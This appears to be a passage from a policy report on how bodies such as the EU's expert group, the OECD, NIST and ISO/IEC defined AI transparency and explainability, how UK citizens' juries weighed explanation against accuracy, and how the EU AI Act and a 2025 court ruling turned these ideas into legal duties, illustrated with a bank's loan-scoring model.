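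A less obvious question was whether a model that a company has retrained is still the system people had come to trust. This is a practical problem for a bank. A loan officer may spend a year learning that the model is too harsh on the self-employed. If the bank then retrains it on new data, the officer's experience is partly of a model the bank no longer uses.

The group answered the question about AI and people directly, by choosing both. Its answer to the first question is weaker. It defines "trustworthy" as lawful, ethical and robust, but a critic could still ask why it doesn't just use those three words. The group wants explanations to suit different people but doesn't distinguish an engineer's trust from a customer's. It also wants systems to be trustworthy throughout their life cycle, which implies that someone should check a model again after retraining, but it doesn't say how far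 users should then rebuild their trust from scratch.

Loi and co-authors also doubted that transparency is central to trust. They wrote that a mark of trusting others is arguably the willingness to rely on them without being able, or even needing, to check what they do. People who trust a system are unlikely to ask many questions about it, so transparency plays only a complementary role.

The group didn't accept AlgorithmWatch's view. In the draft, it called transparency "key to building and maintaining citizen's trust", and in the final text it makes nearly the same claim about explicability. The experiments on disclosure are closer to AlgorithmWatch's view, since people often trusted less when they were told that AI had been used.

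The response does contain a good argument for transparency, though. Loi and co-authors argue that accountability is pointless if nobody has the information, skills, motivation and time to assess an AI system. Like Jacovi and colleagues, they would have a competent minority check systems for everyone else, but they add that experts can't foresee every unfair result, so the people affected also need to know what to look out for.

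Their comments on scoring apply most directly to lending. In the draft, the group said that when anyone scores citizens for a limited purpose, the procedure should be fully transparent and people should ideally be able to opt out. Loi and co-authors asked what opting out would involve, including whether a human would decide without using any statistics. They also asked who would bear the cost, given that a person without a credit score may be unable to get credit.

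In the final text, the group recommends an opt-out only where people can use it without detriment. Where they can't, it says they must be able to challenge and correct their scores. The group also warns that transparency can't ensure fairness. These changes closely fit the objection, and correcting a false record of a missed payment would help most applicants more than opting out. But Smuha doesn't mention the point, and the group could have thought of it on its own.

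### What industry and others wanted

ETNO, a trade body for telecom operators, supported the goal of trustworthy AI and thought an ethical approach could give European products a competitive advantage. It asked for "strong proportionality and risk-based principles" and for more detail on how companies would formally endorse the guidelines. In the final text, the need for explicability depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is roughly a risk-based principle. Smuha confirms that several respondents wanted more emphasis on context and that the group tried to provide it, but she doesn't name the respondents.

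The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sympathetic to industry, made much blunter criticisms in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It called the idea that user trust would make Europe competitive in AI "wishful thinking", and expected quality, cost and innovation to matter more.

It also accused the group of conflating transparency with explainability. It defined transparency as disclosing an algorithm's code or data, and explainability as making the algorithm interpretable to end users. It wanted the group to drop both requirements, arguing that they hold algorithms to a standard that humans don't meet, can rule out more accurate systems, and could force companies to give away their code. Instead, it proposed "algorithmic accountability", under which an operator has controls to verify that a system works as intended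 and to find and fix harmful results.

The complaint about terminology was fair, but the think tank's definition of transparency made the requirement look harsher than it was. The group had asked organisations to be open about their choices of data and their development processes, which a bank can do without publishing code. The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks. The Center for Data Innovation cites loans as an example of a decision that people in Europe receive without knowing the reasons, but US law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, whether or not they use an algorithm. And an operator's own controls might improve the bank's model without giving a refused applicant any information.

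The group kept both requirements. It gave explainability its own heading but left it under transparency, which only partly addressed the complaint about terminology. It also clarified that auditability need not mean making business secrets public, which addressed the worry about code.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), an American advocacy group, wanted transparency for a different reason. It argued that explicability should help people appeal decisions and obtain redress, since AI systems will keep making mistakes however careful their developers are. It also warned against assuming that people accept a system once it has been explained to them, since they may have had no real choice about using it. The final text's remark about contesting decisions is consistent with the Center's argument, but the expert group had already included redress in the draft, under the principle of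 justice, so it may have just connected two of its own ideas.

The Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland (2019), Germany's main Protestant church body, objected to one phrase, in which the group wrote of using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI". The church worried that this treated ethics as a means to some other end. The final version replaced "brand" with "approach", though any careful editor might have made the same change without the church's response.

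Smuha links some of the changes to the comments. Respondents asked what to do when principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. For example, a bank that discloses its formula might help some applicants understand a refusal but help others cheat. Under the guidelines, an organisation shouldn't go ahead with a system in its existing form if no trade-off is ethically acceptable. AlgorithmWatch also wanted a procedure for weighting the principles, but the group didn't supply one. Respondents also thought that "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" was too narrow a goal, because the guidelines should apply to any AI used in Europe, wherever it comes from.

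On other matters, the responses conflicted. Some respondents found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. They were also split over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence, as were the group's members, who argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. On the same day as the final guidelines, the group published its own summary of the feedback and how it had dealt with it.

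### The charge of ethics washing

In his slides, Metzinger defines ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. Several respondents had a similar worry. The draft had grouped fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles in the first of its two components of trustworthy AI. Critics thought this blurred the difference between what the law requires and what a company might volunteer to do.

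The group asked a small "legal task force" to go through the text and remove this risk. Smuha says this is how "lawful" and "ethical" became separate components. The change makes it harder for a bank to present its compliance with credit law as a sign of high ethical standards. The group also gave more prominence to its statement in the draft that it didn't intend the guidelines to replace or discourage regulation.

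This didn't satisfy Metzinger. In his April article, he wrote that the story of trustworthy AI was about developing future markets, and that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. In his slides, he described the guidelines as strongly dominated by industry and lacking in substance, but also as an "excellent first step".

Smuha replies that the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, and that expert groups have no power to make binding rules. Critics who object that the guidelines aren't binding are therefore blaming the wrong people. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. In its second document, published in June 2019, the expert group asked the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect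 people's lives.

The reply is a good defence of the members, who had no power to pass a law. It is a weaker defence of the Commission, which had chosen what to ask them for. It also doesn't explain the missing red lines, because the members could still have called some uses of AI unacceptable in a non-binding document.

Metzinger's definition of ethics washing depends on what the organisers intended, which is hard to prove either way. The EU later passed a law on AI, so the guidelines didn't replace regulation for good, but it is less clear whether they delayed it.

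By 2020 Metzinger had almost the opposite complaint. He and Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission's new white paper on AI contained hardly any ethics. They welcomed its proposal to check AI systems before companies sell them in Europe, but thought it wrong to limit the checks to high-risk sectors. They said the Commission hadn't waited for the group's final results or even sent members a copy of the paper, and concluded that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission had also ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

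## How did other bodies choose their definitions, and what does the public ask for?

Experts also drafted the other main definitions, but governments made the final decision at the OECD and UNESCO, as did national standards bodies at ISO/IEC and the agency itself at NIST. Outsiders could comment on some of the drafts, but they can rarely tell who asked for a particular phrase in the final text. In England, two citizens' juries considered how much explanation people want from AI. Most jurors would give up explanations for greater accuracy in health care, but not in recruitment or criminal justice.

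### Four procedures

| Body | Who could speak | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 55 members of an expert group, then national officials | Ministers, in May 2019 |
| NIST | Anyone who sent comments or came to a workshop | NIST, in January 2023 |
| UNESCO | Experts, then member states | Member states, in 2021 |
| ISO/IEC | Experts from national standards bodies, and some partner organisations | National standards bodies, in 2025 for the two newest documents |

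The OECD's committee on the digital economy agreed in May 2018 to form a group of experts, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the background notes in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text in March 2019, and ministers adopted it in May. The OECD published an account of the group's work that November, so outsiders can compare that work with the adopted text.

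The word "expert" is a little misleading. Of the 55 members the OECD lists, 31 came in national delegations, which were mostly officials, and two came from the European Commission. These 33 people held 60% of the seats in the group, whose text then went to a committee of governments. Business had four seats, trade unions two, civil society two and the technical community one. The OECD invited the other 13 members, who included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Harvard and MIT.

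Forty-two countries signed the OECD's AI principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Six of them, including Argentina, Brazil and Peru, weren't OECD members, and none of the six had sent a delegate to the expert group. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had sent delegates but didn't sign.

A working party prepared the OECD's 2024 revision. The OECD's *About AIGO* describes its members as mainly national officials. (The working party is easy to confuse with the earlier expert group because both use the acronym AIGO.) In its summary of the revision, the OECD says the aim was to clarify what information organisations should provide, but it doesn't say which governments wanted organisations to give plain information only "where feasible and useful".

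NIST gave outsiders more time to comment than the EU's expert group, which took comments on its draft for six weeks. Congress had told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, and work began in July 2021, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. In 18 months, NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST's *AI RMF Development* calls the process consensus-driven, but commenters had no vote on the wording.

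NIST also publishes comments on at least some of its documents. The comments on a separate draft about explainable AI include an attachment from David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The attachment is a copy of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, practical guidance that the institute wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The public can't see what NIST did with it. Similarly, NIST's drafts show that it divided transparency, explainability and interpretability differently in 2021 and 2023, but not whether a commenter persuaded NIST or its staff changed their minds on their own.

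NIST is now trying to involve people earlier through its Zero Drafts pilot. It collects ideas, writes a thorough preliminary draft, takes more comments and then submits the result to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The standards organisation can change the text again, so commenters may have to follow two procedures.

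UNESCO's text also began as a draft by experts, which member states negotiated before adopting. A phrase may therefore be in the final version because the experts found it clearest or because all the diplomats could accept it.

At ISO/IEC, national standards bodies send experts to a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. One of its working groups drafts the documents on trustworthiness, including TS 6254 on explainability and 12792 on transparency. The experts go through the comments on each draft at special meetings. Slides from 2024 by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 report that the meeting on TS 6254 ended with "strong consensus" and that the project had needed a nine-month extension, but do not describe what people had disagreed about. A marked-up draft of 12792 from ISO/IEC (2025) shows the edits made between July 2024 and May 2025. In the opening pages, which are free to read, nearly all the edits concern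 layout, and the sentence that defines transparency is unchanged.

These bodies also shared people. An assistant director-general of UNESCO and a managing director from IEEE sat in the OECD's expert group, and the chair of SC 42 contributed to the group's subgroups. Their agreement that transparency matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be. The overlap also makes it unlikely that they define transparency differently because they did not know of one another's work.

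### One workshop and two standards

The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that encourages people to take part in writing AI standards, hosted 21 people at the Alan Turing Institute on 11 January 2023 to discuss early drafts of TS 6254 and 12792. According to the Hub's *Event review*, they came from companies, government, regulators, civil society and academia. Two experts already working on the standards, Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, guided the discussion. The Hub posted the group's definitions online for comment until 1 February and planned to send a final version to the ISO/IEC working group.

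The table compares the proposals in AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* with the wording ISO/IEC (2025) published in TS 6254.

| Term | Workshop, January 2023 | TS 6254, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" | "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders" |
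| Explainability (algorithms) | The system can "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" | The system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" |
| Explainability (policy) | Ability to provide useful "explanatory information beyond the AI system's results" | No separate definition |
| Interpretability | Ease of comprehending a system's objective, "the reasons for the system's behavior" and more | Treated under explainability |

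The workshop's proposal on transparency seems to have had little effect. ISO/IEC took the published definition from its 2022 vocabulary, which predates the workshop, and changed only "made available" to "communicated". That change probably didn't come from the workshop, because the workshop's own proposal began with the word "availability".

The five adjectives that were dropped would have helped loan applicants. A bank might consider ten pages of statistics appropriate information, but it could hardly call them understandable. The participants themselves remarked that full disclosure may not be meaningful or accessible.

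The workshop wanted explainability to mean that a system correctly gives its own reasons. That would have excluded a tool that attributes a refusal to an applicant's postcode when the model used only income. ISO/IEC's definition doesn't include the word "correctly", although a false account would hardly help people understand why they were refused.

The closest match is the phrase "the reasons for the system's behavior", which the workshop used to define interpretability and ISO/IEC uses to define explainability. ISO/IEC may have taken the phrase from the workshop, but this can't be established. The workshop participants were amending existing drafts, which may already have contained it, and Aufrant was contributing to TS 6254 anyway. ISO/IEC credits only the subcommittee in its foreword and doesn't mention the workshop there or in the introduction.

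The online discussion shows more clearly how an outsider might have influenced the standards. Three people commented. One thought a model should count as interpretable only if experts in the subject can predict its outputs fairly easily. Leon Smith promised to represent this view in the working group, but suspected that the other experts would say it doesn't hold in all cases. Another wanted people to have confidence in a system rather than trust it, and attributed the point to Alan Winfield, who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001. She also thought "truthful" was a stricter requirement than "faithful", and Leon Smith replied that he had switched to "truthful" for now. Such comments would probably have had no effect without someone like him to bring them to the working group.

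### Two juries

In 2018 the British government asked the ICO and the Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions. To find out what the public wanted, the ICO and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear evidence for several days, discuss it and answer questions about policy. *Project explAIn Interim report* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describe the results.

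The juries met in Coventry and Manchester in February 2019, for five days each. The organisers chose 18 people for each jury from 451 applicants. They tried to match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received £500. *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence*, by the Jefferson Center, which ran the sessions, describes the recruitment as random selection. Van der Veer and colleagues report that people answered advertisements, and that 32 of the 36 jurors came through a job website.

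The jurors first heard from four experts, including Winfield, who argued for putting explanations first, and a computer scientist, who argued for accuracy. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders could join a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. For each, they chose between three imaginary systems, including one with a full explanation, which lets people trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, and one with a partial explanation, which shows which variables matter but not how.

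| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | 85% | Partial | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | 95% | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B and the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. The clear preference for a compromise in recruitment therefore comes only from the Coventry jury.

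### Why the jurors wanted some decisions explained

In the medical cases, jurors mostly cared about getting the right result quickly. They noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke, and that patients can't change the facts behind the diagnosis. One group compared the kidney match to a lottery, saying "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". This is a good point about the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient who has waited two years without a match might well want to know why.

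Jurors had more uses for explanations in the other two cases. A rejected job applicant could use one to challenge the decision or learn what to improve. Accuracy also seemed less important to jurors in recruitment, since there isn't necessarily one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could start a conversation between the police and the offender. They worried about biased data in both cases, though some pointed out that human decisions are often biased too and that AI might correct this.

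Choosing system A over system C would mean accepting 250 wrong decisions in every 1,000 instead of 50. To make up the difference, A's explanations would have to help people find and reverse 200 of those 250 mistakes, or 80%. That would be difficult, especially since nobody complains about a mistake in their favour, such as a wrongly awarded place on the rehabilitation programme.

Some jurors replied that the accuracy figures meant less in criminal justice. One doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another thought the data were subjective. If a system's accuracy is measured against biased records, a score of 95% partly reflects how well it has learned the bias.

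The organisers may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and from someone who supports people after a stroke. In the other two cases, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant. The ICO and the Turing Institute admit that they may have overemphasised accuracy and that their questions encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. When they showed the results to people from industry, some asked whether the jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

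The trade-off may also have been false. The organisers knew that some experts reject it, but kept it to give the jurors a clear choice. If Rudin is right that simple models can predict arrests about as well as complicated ones, the jurors who chose system A for offenders may have given up accuracy unnecessarily.

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may not match what citizens want, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each field. The first conclusion seems right about the jurors. But although 33 of the 36 voted for the kidney-matching system that gives no explanation, 13 thought it very or fairly important for an individual to receive one. Jurors can think that a hospital should buy the most accurate system and also that a patient who asks for reasons should get some.

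### From the juries to the guidance

The ICO and the Turing Institute listed seven features of a decision that seemed to affect what people want explained. The finished guidance has five: the field, the impact on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. *What are the contextual factors?* traces these five to the ICO's research, "particularly with members of the public".

The guidance distinguishes six kinds of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on the person. For urgent decisions, it suggests first explaining what the result means for the person and how safe and reliable the system is. The reasons matter more when people can change the facts behind a decision. The ICO's example is a bank customer who might change their spending after a refusal. These priorities closely follow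 the jurors' thinking.

Under the guidance, organisations should explain the basic reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it, even for something as minor as a product recommendation. In this respect the guidance goes further than the jurors did, since none of the 36 had concluded that AI decisions need an explanation in every context. The ICO had good grounds to go further, because data protection law already gave people some rights to information, regardless of the jurors' views.

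The ICO also writes that mortgage applicants will expect reasons that match established lending standards. This is plausible, but the juries never discussed lending. The closest case they discussed was recruitment, where people also worry about bias and can change some of the facts behind a decision. The jurors would probably have wanted loan refusals explained too.

In March 2019, 57 people from companies, public bodies and charities took part in three industry discussions. They found the jurors' wishes fairly modest. Some said that organisations blame technical difficulty for not explaining decisions when the real obstacle is cost. One participant said that more people might use their rights if more knew about them, which some organisations might not welcome.

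When the ICO published a draft of the guidance in December 2019, it cited the jurors' view that AI explanations should resemble human ones in situations where a human would usually give an explanation. The guidance is now under review because of a 2025 law, and the ICO (2026) consulted from March to May on new draft guidance about automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO warns organisations in the new draft against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms". Some jurors had feared in 2019 that people wouldn't understand the explanations they got.

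### How the question affects the answer

People ask for more explanation when it appears to involve no trade-off. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but the researchers hadn't asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

The RSA, a British charity, ran citizens' juries on the same three fields and heard different concerns. The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants wanted human oversight of stop-and-search decisions and an outside body to audit recruitment. In health care, they worried that AI would lack the emotional depth to deal with patients. This worry is consistent with the ICO's results, because the ICO's jurors accepted unexplained kidney matches partly because they assumed that a doctor would still give patients the news and answer questions.

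More recent exercises have covered broader questions. When BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced TS 6254 in September 2025, it cited a poll from the previous year in which 62% of people wanted a standard way to flag concerns or mistakes in AI tools. A loan applicant with the wrong income on file could find that more useful than an explanation. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event at which 99 people discussed AI. The event's recommendations covered skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Unlike the juries, neither exercise involved weighing explanations against accuracy.

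The juries' answers may also be out of date. A Coventry juror told the Jefferson Center that they had thought of AI "as being something in films". Few people would think of it that way now, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may have different views on whether a machine should give reasons.

### Who was missing

The jurors applied mostly online, so the oldest people were probably underrepresented. In 2019 only 47% of people aged 75 or over in the UK used the internet, compared with 91% of all adults. People with few qualifications were also slightly underrepresented, and so were people with jobs, perhaps because few of them could take a week off. Small and medium-sized firms made up only a small proportion of the organisations at the industry discussions, though they are more than 99% of British businesses. The OECD cites the cost to small firms as one reason for caution about requiring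 explanations, so hearing from more of them would be useful.

The OECD's expert group had no national delegation from Africa, South America or South Asia. People who want to comment on a published ISO/IEC document have to go through their national standards body, and they have to buy TS 6254 to read past the sample pages. A bank can easily afford to buy it, but an applicant whom the bank has refused probably doesn't know that it exists. The past borrowers whose records were used to train the model don't know that they have anything to comment on.

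### What experts and the public can settle

Even the experts on a single ISO/IEC subcommittee have found it hard to define transparency consistently. Their 2022 vocabulary requires that information be "made available", TS 6254 requires that it be "communicated", and ISO/IEC 12792 requires that stakeholders "receive" it. A bank that put its lending criteria on an obscure web page would meet the first definition but probably not the third.

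The applicant is a better judge of whether the bank's letter made sense to her and she can act on it. The jurors made useful points about this kind of question, such as that feedback helps only if it identifies what to improve. They could not judge how accurate a system was, and the organisers gave them the figures.

ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way" and applies the word to products and data as well as organisations. An auditor can use this definition, but Ryan could reply that it only describes reliability that can be checked, and a unanimous vote of the national bodies wouldn't settle whether machines can be trusted. Under this definition, a bad lending model could also count as trustworthy if borrowers expect the lender to treat them badly and the model verifiably does so.

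The juries' choices don't refute Ryan either. The 33 jurors who chose the unexplained system for kidneys were willing to rely on a machine the organisers described as 95% accurate. Their confidence can't have been warranted trust, because the machine was imaginary and warranted trust must be caused by actual trustworthiness.

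## How has the guidance entered law?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, cites the expert group's 2019 guidelines and makes parts of their transparency requirement binding. It splits the requirement into duties that different organisations owe to different people. Most of the duties relevant to a loan-scoring model were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, an applicant who is refused a loan and wants to know why must rely mainly on data protection law, under which the EU's highest court recognised a right to an explanation in 2025.

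### What the Act kept from the guidelines

The Act cites the guidelines in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. *Recital 27*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the group's seven requirements, now described as "non-binding ethical principles", and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Under transparency, it includes traceability, explainability, and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers what the system can and can't do, and affected people what their rights are. This is the closest the Act comes to defining transparency, which doesn't appear in its list of definitions.

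The recital is close to the group's own account, but it changes who gets the information. In the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, people who interact with a system should be told its capabilities and limitations, and explanations should suit whoever receives them. In the recital, only deployers are told the capabilities and limitations. The summary also includes transparent business models, which the recital leaves out. Under the recital, a loan applicant should be told her rights but has no claim to know how well the bank's model works, which could be a reasonable exchange if the rights are good ones.

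### Who owes what to whom

If the bank buys its scoring model from a supplier, then under the Act the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe in the loan example | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Supplier | Bank | Instructions for using the scoring model | 2 December 2027 |
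| Article 26 | Bank | Applicant | Notice that it uses a high-risk system in deciding | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50 | Maker of the bank's chatbot | Customer | Notice that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53 | Maker of a general-purpose model | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | Documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Bank | Applicant | Explanation of the AI's role and of the decision | 2 August 2026, but disputable |

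*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the supplier to design the model so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the model's purpose, its accuracy and anything foreseeable that could make it less accurate. They must also cover the training data and the model's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and the model's ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable". A supplier could use these qualifications to leave out the information the bank needs when a self-employed applicant complains.

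The instructions also don't have to reach everyone at the bank. In its answers about Article 50, the Commission treats a company as the deployer, not the employees who act on its instructions. On the same reading of Article 13, a supplier could comply by giving the risk department a manual, even if the loan officer sees only a red, amber or green light. (The Act has separate rules on human oversight, which may require more.)

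At this stage, the applicant is entitled to learn only that the deployer uses a model, not what the model did. Article 26, as the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises it, requires deployers to tell people that they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. None of the duties in the table is owed to the past borrowers whose records trained the model.

Whether the Act covers the simplest scoring models is also debatable. The Act defines an AI system partly by the system's capacity to infer from input how to generate outputs such as predictions. In guidance from February 2025, the Commission suggested that some uses of logistic regression fall outside this definition. A bank that uses a ten-variable regression might argue that it has no obligations under the Act, even though an applicant would probably find that model the easiest to understand.

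### Telling people that they face AI

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty to disclose an AI system applies only when the system communicates directly with a person in a genuine two-way exchange. Systems that work in the background are exempt, as are systems that reach people through a human intermediary. A scoring model whose result a loan officer passes on to the customer is exempt on both grounds. The bank's chatbot is covered, so its provider must design it to tell customers from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

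If the officer uses a language model to write the refusal letter, the applicant may never find out. The model's provider generally has to mark generated text, but the mark is machine-readable and she wouldn't notice it. The bank has to label AI-written text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a private letter doesn't qualify. Even published text wouldn't need a label if a competent person examined its substance, not just its spelling, and the bank took editorial responsibility for it.

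These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. National authorities handle most enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission says that a notice lets people calibrate their trust. A notice may help someone avoid mistaking a chatbot for a loan officer, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot is wrong. In the experiments on disclosure, notices often just lowered people's trust.

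### Documentation passed along a chain

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most chatbots. Their makers must document them for regulators and companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. The bank's scoring model isn't general-purpose, but the supplier may have added a language model to read applicants' bank statements. In that case, the language model's maker must give the supplier information about the model, the supplier must give the bank instructions, and the bank may have to give the applicant an explanation.

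The applicant has a claim only against the last organisation in this chain. If the language model misreads irregular income and its maker never documented the weakness, even an honest bank can't tell her about it.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU says it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities.

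The treatment of older systems may matter more to applicants than the delay. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. One sale is enough to count. A supplier that sold its scoring model to a single bank in November 2027 could keep selling the same model to other banks for years without meeting the new requirements. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but this doesn't help customers of a private bank.)

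This gives banks a reason not to update old models. It is unclear whether retraining a model on recent repayments would count as a significant change of design, so a cautious bank might keep using a model trained on old data. That would be bad for applicants whose circumstances the old data describe poorly.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that would have helped loan officers understand explanations. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

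### Guidelines, codes and a late standard

The articles are short, so companies depend on other documents for the detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50, came out on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began.

Independent experts drafted two codes of practice, which are voluntary ways of showing compliance. Thirteen experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Six wrote the code on marking and labelling. They began work in September 2025, consulted more than 187 participants in three rounds and published the result on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies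 that would have to comply could comment on both codes, whereas company representatives in the 2019 expert group helped write the text.

The code for general-purpose models includes a form for documenting a model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency duties. A company that signs neither code still has to obey the law, and the Commission warns that companies that don't sign the labelling code may get more requests for information.

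Neither code covers loan scoring. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Following a code of practice doesn't create that presumption. Genovesi and colleagues concluded that definitions of transparency in the documents they compared, including the Act, often remain vague, and that standards would need to clarify them before anyone could apply the Act consistently.

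The standard on transparency is still a draft, and its scope has changed at least twice. An early plan, recorded by Serbia's standards body ISS, put logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. By March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) put transparency and human oversight together in a third part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists transparency separately as part 2, numbered prEN 18229-2. The parts on logging and human oversight have reached formal consultation. CEN-CENELEC's draft of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging is dated May, and DIN's edition of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on human oversight was open for comment in Germany until 7 October.

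On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A bank could use the standard to organise its checks on a scoring model, but not to find out how much the bank must tell an applicant.

Outsiders have trouble following the work on these standards, including the one on transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, asks the Commission to address this with the organisations that write the standards.

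### The €10 phone contract

The most detailed legal account of what an explanation must contain comes from a case about a mobile phone contract. An operator in Austria refused the €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that because of trade secrets it didn't have to add to what it had already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The agency lost in 2019 but still told her nothing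 more, and the city council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, found that she had received enough information.

The score the agency sent her also looked wrong, because it indicated very good credit, although the refusal was based on a profile that classed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

A Viennese court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same value for age. The agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court asked the EU's highest court whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

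In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. The Court began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch version means something like "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Polish "important", while the English and German can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court held that these meanings complement one another, so a company can't pick the least demanding one.

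It then considered what the information is for. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their own view, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

### Why a formula isn't enough

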